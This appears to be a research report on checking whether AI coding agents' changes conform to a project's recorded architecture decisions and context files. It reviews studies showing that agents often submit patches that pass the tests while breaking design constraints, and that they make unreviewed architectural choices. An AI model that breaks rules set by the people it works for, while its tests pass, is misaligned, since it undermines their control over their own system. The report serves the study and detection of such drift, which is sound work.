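# Detecting when coding agents drift from a project's documented architecture

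## What a project's architecture is, how it is recorded, and what counts as drift

A program's software architecture consists of its main parts, the ways those parts may use one another, and the reasons for that arrangement. *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992) defines it as elements, form and rationale, where form means the constraints on the elements. Architectural choices are hard to undo because so much later code depends on them. The people on a project usually have an intended architecture, which is the structure and rules they say the system should have. The code has its own structure, the implemented architecture, and the two tend to diverge as the program changes. Conformance checking compares the two to find where the code contradicts the intended architecture. Researchers have built methods for it since the 1990s.

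Much new code now comes from coding agents, which are language models that read a project's files, edit them, run commands and submit changes with little human help. An agent can deliver the feature someone asked for and still break a design rule that the person took for granted. If nobody notices, the change stays in the code that the next agent reads.

### Components and dependencies

A component is a part of a program with its own job, often a single folder of source files. It depends on another component when its code uses the other's code. For example, it might call a function (a named piece of code that does one task) or import a file, which makes that file's functions available. Dependencies determine how far a change spreads. If ten components access the database directly, a team that replaces the database has to rework all ten.

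Take an online shop, invented for illustration, with six components:

- **web** produces the pages that customers see
- **orders** handles purchases
- **customers** looks after names, addresses and other customer records
- **storage** saves and fetches data on behalf of the rest
- **audit** keeps a log of who changed what
- **database** holds the data, and code reaches it through a ready-made library, the database driver

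The shop's team has made three decisions about this structure:

- Decision 1: only storage may use the database driver.
- Decision 2: every change to a customer record goes into the audit log.
- Decision 3: customer data stays in EU data centres.

### Architecture decision records

A newcomer reading the shop's code could see that web never uses the database driver, but not whether the team forbids this or has never needed it. Somebody has to write the intention down separately. Perry and Wolf complained that developers make do with a single view of their system, the implementation, which they likened to a building with no skin and every detail visible.

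One common way to do so is the architecture decision record (ADR), a short document that states one design decision, its context and its consequences. Michael Nygard introduced the name and the form in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), although, as the entry *Architecture Decision Record* on Martin Fowler's website points out, the idea of a decision log is older. Nygard's form has five parts. Filled in for Decision 2, it might look like this:

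```
ADR 2: Audit log for customer records

Context:      Customers and support staff sometimes disagree about
              who changed an address. The shop keeps no history.
Decision:     We will write every change to a customer record to the
              audit log, through the audit component.
Status:       Accepted
Consequences: Staff can trace any change. Every new feature that edits
              a customer record needs one more call, and forgetting
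              that call causes no visible error.
```

Nygard wanted records of one or two pages, numbered in sequence and stored in the project's repository (the folder that holds the code and its history). When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it "superseded", with a pointer to the replacement. A tool or agent that reads all the records to check code against them will therefore find decisions that are no longer in force, and the status line may be the only sign that they were reversed.

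The main argument for ADRs is that they help people who join a project later. Nygard wrote that newcomers who don't know the reasons for an old decision can only accept or reverse it blindly. Reversing it is risky because the decision may support a non-functional requirement (a demand on qualities such as security or speed rather than features) that nobody has tested yet. His evidence that the records help was slight. It came from a few months of use and from six to ten developers, who all said they valued the context. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) describes ADRs as rare in open-source projects.

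### Coding agents and context files

Earlier AI tools for programmers mostly completed the line or function that a person was typing. *Agentic Much?* (2026) explains that an agent can start from a task description and produce a whole pull request, which is a bundle of changes submitted for review. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work on a task into three phases that blend together and repeat: gathering context (e.g. searching and reading files), taking action (editing files) and verifying the result (e.g. running tests).

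Coding agents have spread quickly. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found traces of agents in about 72% of 12,794 GitHub projects created after late August 2025, against about 26% of older projects. A single configuration file counts as a trace, so the figures show how many projects have adopted agents, but little about how much code the agents wrote. Many of the new projects are AI tools, whose developers are presumably keener on agents than most.

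An agent begins each session with no memory of the project beyond what its tools load for it. Developers therefore write context files, which the agent loads at the start of every session. Claude Code uses a file named CLAUDE.md; many other agents use AGENTS.md. According to the latter format's own site, AGENTS.md, more than 60,000 open-source projects use it, and it has no required fields. The shop's file might read:

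```
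## Project structure
- src/web/ - pages that customers see
- src/customers/ - customer records
- src/storage/ - saves and fetches data

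## Architecture rules
- Only src/storage/ may import the database driver.
- Log every change to a customer record through src/audit/.
- Customer data stays in EU data centres.

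## Tests
- Run the full test suite before finishing.
```

Ghimire and Damian call the part about folders a map and the part about rules a rulebook. Real files vary widely. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 of them and labelled a sample of 332 by hand. Testing instructions appeared in 75.9% of the sample and architecture in 68.1%, but security in only 14.8%. The first rule in the shop's file is therefore fairly ordinary, while a rule about where customer data may live is probably less common. The median file length was between about 340 and 540 words, depending on the agent. Developers mostly add to these files and seldom delete from them.

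How a developer words a rule affects whether anyone can check it. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, gives "Follow the existing architecture" as an example of an instruction that identifies no rule, and recommends naming the two packages and which one may import the other. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of the instructions to agents came without a reason. An agent with only the context file therefore has the shop's rule about the driver but would need the ADR to judge whether an unusual case deserves an exception.

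A coding agent can also fail to follow a rule in a context file. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* states that Claude treats the file as context, not enforced configuration, and that longer files reduce adherence. A rule may also already be broken on the day it is written, as Ghimire and Damian confirmed for 33 of 184 dependency rules (18%).

### Three patches that pass the tests

If the shop's owner asks an agent to add a way for customers to change their delivery address, three attempts might produce three different patches (sets of edits to the project's files).

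**Patch A** adds a form to web and makes web write the new address directly to the database through the driver. It logs the change through audit, so it breaks only Decision 1.

**Patch B** has web hand the address to customers, which saves it through storage as it should. Nothing calls audit. This breaks Decision 2.

In **Patch C**, the agent gets all of that right but breaks Decision 3. It sets a storage region outside the EU in a deployment file, which holds the settings for the machines the shop runs on.

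All three patches can pass every test the shop has. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. One test might sign in as a made-up customer, submit a new address, and reload the account page to check that the address appears. Under Patch A, the address reaches the database by a forbidden route, but the page looks the same. Under Patch B, the page is also correct, and the test doesn't check the audit log. Patch C doesn't change the test's result, because such tests typically run against a temporary database where the region setting has no effect.

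Better tests would help with some of this. A test that changes an address and then checks for a new audit log entry would catch Patch B. But it would cover only address changes, and Decision 2 applies to every change to a customer record, including changes made by features that nobody has built yet. Decision 1 is harder to test because it concerns how the code fits together, and a test that checks only the program's output can't distinguish an allowed route from a forbidden one. Catching Patch A requires a check that inspects the code itself.

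The gap matters more with agents than with human programmers, because agents rely on tests to decide when they are done. According to the AGENTS.md site, an agent will try to run the tests listed in a project's context file and fix any failures before it finishes. Patch A causes no test failures, so the agent has nothing to fix. A human colleague might remember a conversation about keeping the driver inside storage, but the agent has only the context file, whatever else it read, and the passing tests.

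### Erosion, drift and violations

Perry and Wolf distinguished two ways a system can depart from its architecture. Erosion comes from violating the architecture, which they compared to removing load-bearing walls from a building. Drift comes from what they called insensitivity to the architecture. People lose sight of it, and the system loses coherence and clarity of form without any outright violation. Drift in this sense leads less to disasters than to a system that is hard to adapt. It also makes erosion more likely, because developers more easily violate a structure they can no longer see clearly.

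Patches A, B and C are all erosion by these definitions. An example of drift in the 1992 sense would be the agent writing a new postcode check inside web when customers already has one. No decision forbids this, but after twenty such additions nobody can say where the shop's address rules are, and an agent asked to change them may well edit one copy and miss the others.

Later papers did not keep "drift" and "erosion" distinct. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) notes that people often use "erosion" for the whole divergence between the intended and the implemented architecture. *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1997) uses "drift" just as broadly, for design documents and source code moving apart. From here on, this report uses "drift" for any growing gap between the intended and the implemented architecture, which includes both of Perry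 and Wolf's cases. It uses "violation" more narrowly, for a piece of code that contradicts a recorded decision. The distinction matters because a tool that compares code with written rules can find the forbidden import in Patch A but not the duplicate postcode check, which no written rule covers.

### What a conformance check needs

*Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (Mamatin and Salov, 2026) lists three inputs to a typical conformance check: an intended architecture, facts about the implementation, and a mapping between the two.

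For Decision 1, the intended architecture is a single rule that only storage may use the driver. The facts are a list of which file imports what, which a program can extract from the source code without running it. The mapping assigns files to components, because the rule refers to the storage component but the code contains only files and folders. A mapping can be very simple. *The Software Reflexion Model Technique*, from the University of British Columbia, describes a 1990s method for comparing a design with code and gives an example in which one entry assigns the gcc compiler's file loop.c to a module called Optimization. With all three inputs, the check on Patch A is mechanical. A file in src/web/ imports the driver, and src/web/ belongs to web rather than storage, so the patch breaks the rule.

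The other two patches call for different facts.

| Patch | Decision it breaks | Fact that reveals the violation | Where to find that fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only storage may use the database driver | A file in web imports the driver | One line of source code |
| B | Every change to a customer record goes into the audit log | The new code saves a record and never calls audit | The new function and everything it calls |
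| C | Customer data stays in EU data centres | The storage region lies outside the EU | A deployment file |

Patch B is hard to detect because the evidence is a missing call. The customers component already imports audit for its other features, so the patch doesn't change its list of imports. A checker would have to identify which functions change customer records and follow the calls each one makes.

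Patch C is outside the source code. Mamatin and Salov call a mismatch between the running system and the configuration or architecture its team wanted "infrastructure drift". Some existing tools compare running servers with the deployment files in the repository, but they use those files as the record of what the team wants. After Patch C the servers match the file, so such a tool would find nothing wrong. Detecting this drift requires a comparison with Decision 3 itself.

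The mapping also needs upkeep, because agents add files quickly. Suppose the agent puts the code of Patch A in a new folder, src/account/, that no entry in the mapping covers. A checker with the rule "web must not import the driver" would miss the violation because the mapping doesn't include the new folder in web. The rule "only storage may import the driver" would catch it, provided the checker also applied the rule to unmapped files.

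## Whether the written rules are true of the code

When the code conflicts with a written rule, a conformance check doesn't show which is out of date. Suppose a checker flags a file in src/web/ for importing the database driver. The shop's team may have a violation to fix, or it may have abandoned Decision 1 and forgotten to delete the line in AGENTS.md. How useful a check is depends on whether the project writes its decisions down and how well they match the code before any agent changes it.

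### How common and how current decision records are

Few open-source projects have ADRs to check against. In *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub and found that adoption was low but grew every year. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), which reuses their dataset, they searched public repositories for Markdown files that contained the word "decision" and had a path typical of design documents, and a manual check left 921 repositories. That count excludes records in private code or company wikis. About half of the repositories held only one to five ADRs, which Buchgeher and colleagues take as a sign that many teams tried the format without settling on it.

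Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, counted 5,800 ADRs in the same 921 repositories. Developers had opened about 63% of them as "accepted", without a stage at which the team weighs a proposal. That is a loss for readers who want to know the reasons for a decision, but it may matter less for checking code against the records, because a record written after the decision, perhaps even after the code, has a fair chance of matching what the code does.

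Missing status lines are more of a problem. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, read 1,060 ADRs from 36 repositories. They kept only repositories with numbered records in a dedicated folder, so their sample is probably tidier than most. Even so, 283 (27%) had no status that their program could read, while 572 were marked accepted and 59 superseded. A tool designed to skip reversed decisions would have to guess the status of those 283.

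A reversal can also undermine other decisions that keep their "accepted" status. In Content Publisher, a British government project, ADR 9 calls for saving every revision of a document to the application's own database. That makes sense only because ADR 2 had chosen a local data store, yet ADR 9 never mentions ADR 2. If the team reversed the older decision, nothing in the newer record would show that it needed review. Sandulu and colleagues found only two or three accepted records that still depended on a reversed decision, but they checked just 30 of 66 reversals for dependent records with no link to the reversed one.

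### What rules for agents contain

Because ADRs are so rare, the most likely place to find a project's architecture in writing is the files it keeps for agents. For *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects that use AI editors, which are code editors built around a language model, such as Cursor. These editors load a project's rule files much as Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md.

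About 19% of the rules concerned architecture and design, but three quarters of those specified technologies to use or general design principles. Only 195 rules (2.7%) described how the system's parts fit together. The 99 practitioners who answered the accompanying survey rated that category the most important of the 25, at 4.25 out of 5. The largest category was workflow, with instructions such as running the tests before committing.

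How people write these files may explain part of the mismatch. Nearly half of the respondents said they add rules when the AI makes a mistake. That works for mistakes people notice, but the shop's owner would not notice Patch A and so would have no reason to write down Decision 1. Project size probably matters too, since about half of the 83 projects had a single contributor, who has less need than a team to spell out the structure.

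Many rules are also too vague or too dependent on judgement for a program to check. Cai and colleagues screened 1,077 rules for a later analysis and judged that a simple script could verify 281 of them (26%) without false alarms.

### Folders and files

Ghimire and Damian measured how well context files match the code in 3,346 open-source projects. They first checked the folders and files that the context files name. A program collected every path, from both sentences and folder diagrams, and looked for it in the repository. It could not find 2,182 of the 41,090 paths (5.3%).

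Many of the missing paths were not errors. Some were example paths or folders that exist only after a build. The researchers reviewed 180 of the missing paths and judged 42% of them to be real mistakes, so they estimated that about 2.2% of path claims are wrong (5.3% × 0.42). The same procedure gave 3.5% for READMEs, the introductory files that projects write for people.

Slightly more than half of the real errors were there from the start. Some claims described a planned layout that nobody built, and a few gave paths that look invented. The rest went stale when code moved. Ghimire and Damian replayed each project's history commit by commit (a commit is one saved set of changes) and found that somebody corrected or removed 61% of stale claims, usually in the same commit that moved the code. Claims that weren't fixed then tended to stay wrong for months. Agents that run into them later may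 not fix them either. In experiments with three real outdated instructions, *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) found that agents worked around the bad line but never repaired the file.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on 356 repositories and found outdated references in the context files of 23.0% of them. The checker looks for names of functions, libraries, files and the like that were in the code when the context file first appeared and have since vanished. A repository counts toward the 23.0% if it has at least one such name. The checker flagged only 230 of 18,048 references (1.3%), and the typical affected repository had one. When one of the researchers inspected 50 of the alarms, 32 were genuine. The checker also misses names that developers added in later edits,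 so the true share could be higher or lower. Treude and Baltes present their result as a sign that detection is feasible, not as a measure of how common the problem is.

A context file's age may be a poor guide to its reliability. In the sample from *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), the median context file had gone 48 days without an update, but files left unchanged through more commits did not contain more unresolved references. Checking the references directly is easy enough that teams have little reason to rely on the date.

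### Dependency rules

Dependency rules, which state what may import what, fared worse than paths. They are also harder to extract, because a sentence such as "the core must not depend on the GUI" may name no folder at all. Ghimire and Damian first used a keyword filter that looked for words like "never" or "only" near words like "import", which left 1,645 candidate sentences. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then picked out the dependency rules and translated each into a form that a program can test. It saw the project's list of folders, so it could match "the GUI" to a path, and it marked a rule as uncheckable when the match was unclear. For the shop's first rule, the translation would contain roughly this:

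```
Applies to:  src/
Exempt:      src/storage/
Forbidden:   the database driver
```

The first author compared every translated rule with the original sentence and the repository, and corrected or rejected the rule where needed. Of 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule, 176 could be checked. Some of these contained more than one rule, so they yielded 184 rules from 115 projects.

An ordinary import checker, not the language model, determined whether the code followed a rule, based on the import statements in each source file. It skipped tests and examples because such rules usually apply only to production code.

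The checker flagged 51 rules as already broken in the commit that introduced them. Two language-model sessions searched the code and proposed a verdict on each, citing a file and line as evidence, and the first author made the final decision. A second reviewer, who could see the first author's verdicts, accepted 49 of the 51. This left 33 rules confirmed as broken (18% of the 184). Most of the 18 false alarms occurred because the check did not capture what the rule's author meant, for example when the project had listed an exception in another tool's settings. About a third of the alarms were wrong even though a person had reviewed every translated rule beforehand. A team that lets a model turn its context file into checks without review should expect at least that proportion of false alarms.

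The checker also missed some violations. Among 40 rules that it had passed, the review found 5 that the code violated. If the same share applied to all 129 rules that it passed, about 16 more would be broken, bringing the total to roughly a quarter of the rules instead of 18%.

For 26 of the 33 confirmed rules, all of the offending code was older than the project's first context file, so the code already broke the rule when someone wrote it down. Of the 33 rules, 24 came from commits with no trace of an agent, so agents were not the main authors. Only 4 of the 184 rules held at first and were broken later. This suggests that gradual drift played a small part, although the study followed the median file for just 67 days.

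These results don't fit well with the reasons developers give for changing their rules. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 78% of respondents gave correcting AI errors as a reason. But when the researchers analyzed actual changes, they attributed only 6% to that reason. A dependency rule that the code already broke before the context file existed also doesn't look like a response to an agent's mistake.

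Paths may be so much more accurate than rules because, as Ghimire and Damian suggest, a wrong path makes an agent fail visibly, so somebody fixes it. An untrue dependency rule causes no failure, and few projects have a checker that would flag the rule when someone adds it.

### Rules that state facts and rules that state goals

Some of the broken rules make more sense as plans. One project's context file has a rule against importing Material UI, a library of buttons, menus and other interface parts, with a note that the team is "actively removing" it. Another has a rule against using encoding/json, Go's standard package for the JSON data format, in business code. Ghimire and Damian counted the imports that broke each rule, first when the rule was added to the file and again at the end of their study period in early 2026.

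| Rule | Forbidden imports when the rule was new | Forbidden imports at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Do not import Material UI | 132 | 74 |
| Do not import encoding/json in business code | 107 | 107 |
| No dependencies on the legacy folder pkg/og/ | 21 | 21 |

Some rules state a fact about the code that everyone is expected to keep true, so any counter-example is a violation that someone should look at. Others state a goal for the code. The team already knows about the existing counter-examples to these, and only new ones are worth reporting. People word both kinds alike, so "Do not import X" could be either, and most of the files don't specify which is meant.

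If a checker assumes the code already follows a rule that is only a goal, its first run would give the encoding/json team 107 reports, none of them about anything an agent had just done. Someone who has to read that list on every run will probably stop reading it.

For an agent, the confusion starts earlier, while it writes the code. It reads in the context file that business code must not use encoding/json, then opens business code that does. The instruction and the examples, of which there are up to 107, are both evidence of how the team works. A new human colleague would ask somebody which to follow. Ghimire and Damian leave to future experiments the question of what agents do when the code already breaks a dependency rule. On smaller conventions, such as whether to print messages or log them, *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found that agents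 followed the file over the code in 90.1% of their choices.

Xu and Wu treat this as a fault, because in their experiment the file was out of date. They largely fixed it by adding one sentence that tells the agent to follow the existing code when the file and the code disagree. In the Material UI project the same sentence would do harm, because it would tell the agent to keep using the library that the team is trying to remove. The agent sees the same kind of disagreement in both cases, but the right response depends on whether the rule is outdated or describes a change the team hasn't finished making.

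The file itself can settle this. Ghimire and Damian recommend that a rule of this kind state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. Suppose the shop's audit component is older than Decision 1 and still writes its log straight to the database. The line in AGENTS.md could then read:

```
- Only src/storage/ may import the database driver.
  Exceptions: three old files in src/audit/ (writer, export, cleanup).
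  Direction:  we are moving these to src/storage/. Do not add new
              imports of the driver, and do not copy these files.
              Leave them alone unless the task is to move them.
```

The target gives a checker something to test. The exceptions let it ignore the three old files and still report Patch A (rule-based checkers can store such a list as a baseline). From the exceptions, an agent that opens the audit code can also see that the imports there are leftovers it shouldn't copy. The note on direction specifies whether the agent should convert old code it comes across or leave it alone, which the target and exceptions don't cover.

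The list of exceptions needs upkeep too. In the Material UI project it would have had to shrink by 58 imports over the study period, so it makes sense to generate it with a program. A shrinking list would also show that a team is still working toward its goal. The Material UI count fell by almost half, but the count for encoding/json didn't change. Outsiders can't tell from that count alone whether the encoding/json team is waiting for a good moment or has lost interest.

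ADRs have the same gap. "Accepted" means the team has agreed on a decision, but the code may not match it for years. The shop could record its exceptions under Consequences, but Nygard's format has no instruction to do so.

Writing or revising a rule seems to coincide with cleaning up the code. Cai and colleagues followed 160 rules through up to five commits before and after a change to the rule, and had a language model judge whether each commit complied. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. Much of the rise came in the commit that changed the rule, so people or agents presumably often fixed the code and the rule together. The figures therefore don't show that the new wording made later agents behave better. Compliance with rules about system architecture rose by only 3 points, from about 72%.

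### Whether agent-assisted commits break more rules

Ghimire and Damian also used their 184 rules to test whether agents add more violations than people do. They looked at all 7,480 commits that came after a rule and changed at least one file the rule covered. They counted a commit as agent-assisted if it or its pull request carried a visible trace of an agent, such as an agent's account or a line naming Claude as co-author.

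| | Agent-assisted commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that could have broken a rule | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Flagged by the import checker | 7 | 23 |
| Confirmed by human review | 5 | 9 |
| Confirmed per 1,000 commits | 2.9 | 1.6 |

One of the confirmed agent-assisted violations closely resembles Patch A. The commit imported an interface library directly instead of using the project's own wrapper.

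Agents broke rules about 1.8 times as often per commit as people did. But projects differ in how strict their rules are and how much they use agents, so the researchers compared the two groups within each project and then combined the results. The odds of breaking a rule were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits as for other commits (95% interval 0.7 to 10.2). The interval is wide enough that the odds could be somewhat lower for agent-assisted commits or about ten times as high.

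This interval is too wide to settle the question. With two agent-assisted violations instead of five, the agents' rate would have been the lower one. Before review, the checker's alarms came to 0.4% of commits in both groups, so the gap in the overall rates appeared only after reviewers discarded the false alarms. Only 8 of the 51 projects with both kinds of commit had any confirmed violation. When each of those 8 was left out in turn, the odds ratio ranged from 1.9 to 5.4, so it always stayed above 1. Repairs pointed the same way, since agents made 2 of the 29 commits that removed forbidden imports, compared with about 7 expected at equal rates.

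Ghimire and Damian estimate that a study would need about 54,000 such commits, seven times as many as they had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.8-fold difference. The figure is rough because it ignores how commits from the same project resemble one another.

A larger sample would not remove the bias from agent work that leaves no trace. When a developer commits an agent's change under their own name, it ends up in the comparison group of supposedly human commits. If agents do break more rules, this raises that group's rate and makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The researchers checked 53 commits from that group by hand and found that their program had missed an agent's trace in 3, but nobody can count the agent commits that left no trace. Commit size could also distort the comparison, since a one-line fix and a large new feature each count once, and the feature has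 many more chances to add a forbidden import.

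## How coding agents handle architectural constraints in experiments

The comparison of real commits left open whether agents break more rules than people do, and a commit rarely shows why an agent broke one. In an experiment, researchers decide what the agent gets to see and can change one thing at a time. A violation like Patch A, where web writes directly to the shop's database, can have at least three causes:

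- The agent never saw the decision. AGENTS.md didn't mention the driver, and the agent didn't open the ADR.
- The agent saw the decision but followed existing code that contradicts it. It read the rule, then opened the old audit files that import the driver and copied what they do.
- The agent kept to the letter of the decision and missed its purpose. For example, it might add a function to storage that runs any database command it receives, and have web send its commands there. Only storage imports the driver, yet a team that replaced the database would still have to rework web.

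An import checker would flag a forbidden import whether the agent didn't know the rule or was copying old code, but it wouldn't flag the new function in storage. Telling the agent the rule should help most when the agent didn't know it.

The rates below belong to the models in each experiment, and newer models have replaced most of them.

### Decisions the agent has not seen

Many of a project's design decisions are never recorded in an ADR or a context file, but come up in reviewers' comments on pull requests. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned such comments into a test for agents. They started from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which give an agent a real issue from an open-source project and run tests on the agent's patch.

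A language model extracted each design suggestion and its reasons from the projects' review discussions, six comments at a time. It then compared the code before and after each comment to check whether the author had adopted the suggestion. A further step merged related suggestions into constraints, each with a problem, one or more acceptable solutions and the conditions under which they apply. Human annotators reviewed 2,458 proposed pairings of a constraint with an issue and kept 1,787, which cover 495 issues in six projects.

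One constraint, from the web framework Django, requires a function that locks a file to catch only one specific error and let other operating-system errors through. An agent's patch caught all operating-system errors. Many of the constraints are, like this one, smaller than the shop's three decisions, so the results concern design in general more than architecture.

Three language models voted on whether each patch satisfied or violated each constraint, or whether the constraint didn't apply to it.

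| Benchmark | Agent (model) | Passed the tests | Satisfied all applicable constraints | Broke at least one | None applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Lingxi (Kimi K2) | 70% | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| Verified | Sonar (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 74% | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| Verified | Live-SWE-agent (Gemini 3 Pro) | 77% | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| Pro | SWE-agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 13% | 42% | 40% | 19% |
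| Pro | SWE-agent (Kimi K2) | 18% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| Pro | SWE-agent (GPT-5) | 30% | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Pro | SWE-agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 43% | 50% | 37% | 13% |

Whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it respected the constraints. The strongest association for any agent was 0.12, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Yu and colleagues don't separate passing patches that broke a constraint from those to which none applied, but because the association is so weak, the share of passing patches that broke one is probably close to the rate for all patches, roughly 36% to 43%. Models that solve more issues aren't much less likely to break constraints. On the Pro benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its violation rate was only 3 percentage points lower.

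It would be unfair to attribute these rates to carelessness, because some constraints come from the review of the same pull request that fixed the issue, and an agent working on the older code had no way to read them. The human author's first version presumably broke them too, since the reviewer commented on them. The experiment didn't score people's first drafts, so it can't show whether agents do worse.

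In one experiment, each agent was given the architectural constraints for its issue and told to revise its patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 39.9% to 35.3%. Every model tested stayed above 30%, and all but GPT-5 passed fewer tests after revising. In one revised patch, the agent recognised that it should reuse the project's existing functions for finding a minimum and maximum, but the patch still used its own version in some cases.

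Agents not knowing the constraint explains some of the violations, but apparently only a minority. I would put less weight on the exact share that remains, because the language models' verdicts matched those of two human experts in only 80.8% of a sample of 318 patches, and some of the remaining violations may be the models' mistakes.

Withholding the design had a much larger effect when agents built a system from scratch. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had agents write a program for managing a team's tasks. It has five services (users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications), a router that receives outside requests, and an event bus. A service publishes events on the bus, such as "comment added", and the services subscribed to that event react. Services must not call each other directly, and only the service that owns a piece of data may read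 or write it.

In three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only the list of features. In three others, it also received a description of the architecture in ordinary prose. An LLM judge (here a language model that scores code against the design) rated compliance with the constraints at 3.0 out of 10 without the description and 8.0 with it. None of the three runs without the description produced an event bus. Their programs all worked, but they used a flat structure with shared data, which may be a sensible design for so small a program but differed from the one the judge scored against.

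*Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents* (Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, 2026) also found that an architecture document substantially improved conformance. Having the model write an implementation plan before the code further improved correctness and modularity. The three experiments used a single case study and tested one main use of the program, so they are better evidence that these steps help than of how much they help.

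### Decisions that nobody made

Where a project has no decision, the agent makes one. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, surveyed six tools and described five ways this happens:

- Models differ in how they structure code, so choosing a model already affects the design.
- An agent that divides work among sub-agents also draws the boundaries between modules.
- Without explicit rules, an agent falls back on habits from its training data.
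- Project templates come with a framework, a database and a login system already chosen.
- The tool's protocol for connecting to outside services shapes how the finished program connects to them.

People rarely review these choices as architecture, because they arrive together in one large batch of code with no record of the reasons.

Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts. A request to answer questions from a list produced 141 lines of code. Asking for replies in a fixed data format produced 472, and giving the chatbot three tools, such as account lookup, produced 827. These line counts are weak evidence because each prompt ran only once and the more demanding prompts required more code. The last version also included an SQLite database, although the reported prompt mentions only the tools. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement.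 Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) measured such effects on eleven structural metrics and found that the size of the effects depended on the architecture the agent was changing.

A new database like this breaks no recorded decision. If an agent gave the shop a second database for shopping baskets, a checker given the three decisions could pass it, provided the new database used a different driver. The team could add a rule that any new database needs review, one of the checks that Konrad and colleagues suggest. A person would then be alerted to the choice, even if nobody had predicted which database the agent would pick.

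### Constraints that the agent has seen

Giving an agent the design can also make its code work less well. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, asked agents to build the server for a site where people publish articles and comments. Every task used the same specification and the same 291 automatic checks of the server's behaviour. The 80 tasks combined eight web frameworks with ten sets of structural constraints, drawn from three types:

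- **Architecture:** four layers, for requests, business logic, data access and data models, with rules on which may use which
- **Database:** either PostgreSQL or SQLite
- **Object-relational mapper (ORM):** a named library that lets code treat database records as objects

Level 0 had none of these constraints, level 1 had one, level 2 had two and level 3 had all three. Eight combinations of agent and model passed more than half of the checks at level 0. Their average pass rate fell from 78.1% at level 0 to 48.5% at level 3, and the drop for each combination ranged from 14 to 45 points. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Coder-Next, MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5. GPT-5.2, MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5 ran on only 16 of the tasks.

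Broken structural rules account for little of the 30-point average loss. A run that broke a structural rule scored zero, but without that penalty the average loss was still 28 points. Among runs that had constraints and passed the tests, at most 0.7% broke one. The agents mostly produced the requested structure but got the behaviour wrong, for instance by writing database queries that returned the wrong results. Patch A has the opposite problem, with correct behaviour but the wrong structure.

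Most of the loss also came from the database requirement. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in one constraint. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered performance by 19 points, SQLite by 14, the layered architecture by 9, and the ORM by less than 2. Without a database requirement, an agent could presumably keep everything in memory, which is less work and leaves less room for error.

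The 0.7% figure probably underestimates violations. The architecture checker looked for separate folders for at least three of the four layers, and for imports that ran upward, such as data-access code importing request-handling code. The prompt also required agents to reach data access only through the business logic. Request-handling code that imported data access directly would break that rule, but the checker would accept it because the import runs downward. Patch A takes a similar shortcut.

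In 20 further tasks, the researchers removed a feature from a working project that already had layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM, and asked agents to restore it. These tasks are closer to everyday work. The best combination passed every test in 55% of them, but there was no unconstrained version for comparison, so it is unclear whether the structure made the tasks hard.

A small test from December 2025 illustrates how a second demand can lead a model to break a rule. Slater (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation*, asked three models for a book-lending program whose core logic must not import any outside library. The same prompt included a complaint that the core was too slow and a demand for a cache. Llama 3 8B, a small model, broke the import rule in four of five runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in one and GPT-5.1 in none. Claude's violation was importing Python's built-in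 time module, which the prompt arguably allowed. The test used a single prompt with five runs per model, and the models weren't working as agents, so the results can't support a general rate.

The format of the architecture description may also matter. Canedo's main experiment tested six models on the same architecture described in five formats, with three runs per combination, or 90 runs in all. The formats were prose, diagrams with constraints and architecture decision records (ADRs), OpenAPI (a formal description of the program's interface), C4 (a notation for nested components), and TypeScript type definitions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the results.

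| Model | Lowest average score (format) | Highest average score (format) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 (C4) | 8.5 (diagrams) | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 (OpenAPI) | 7.5 (TypeScript) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 (prose) | 6.9 (diagrams) | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.8 (prose) | 6.8 (C4) | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.6 (prose) | 7.3 (OpenAPI) | 1.67 |
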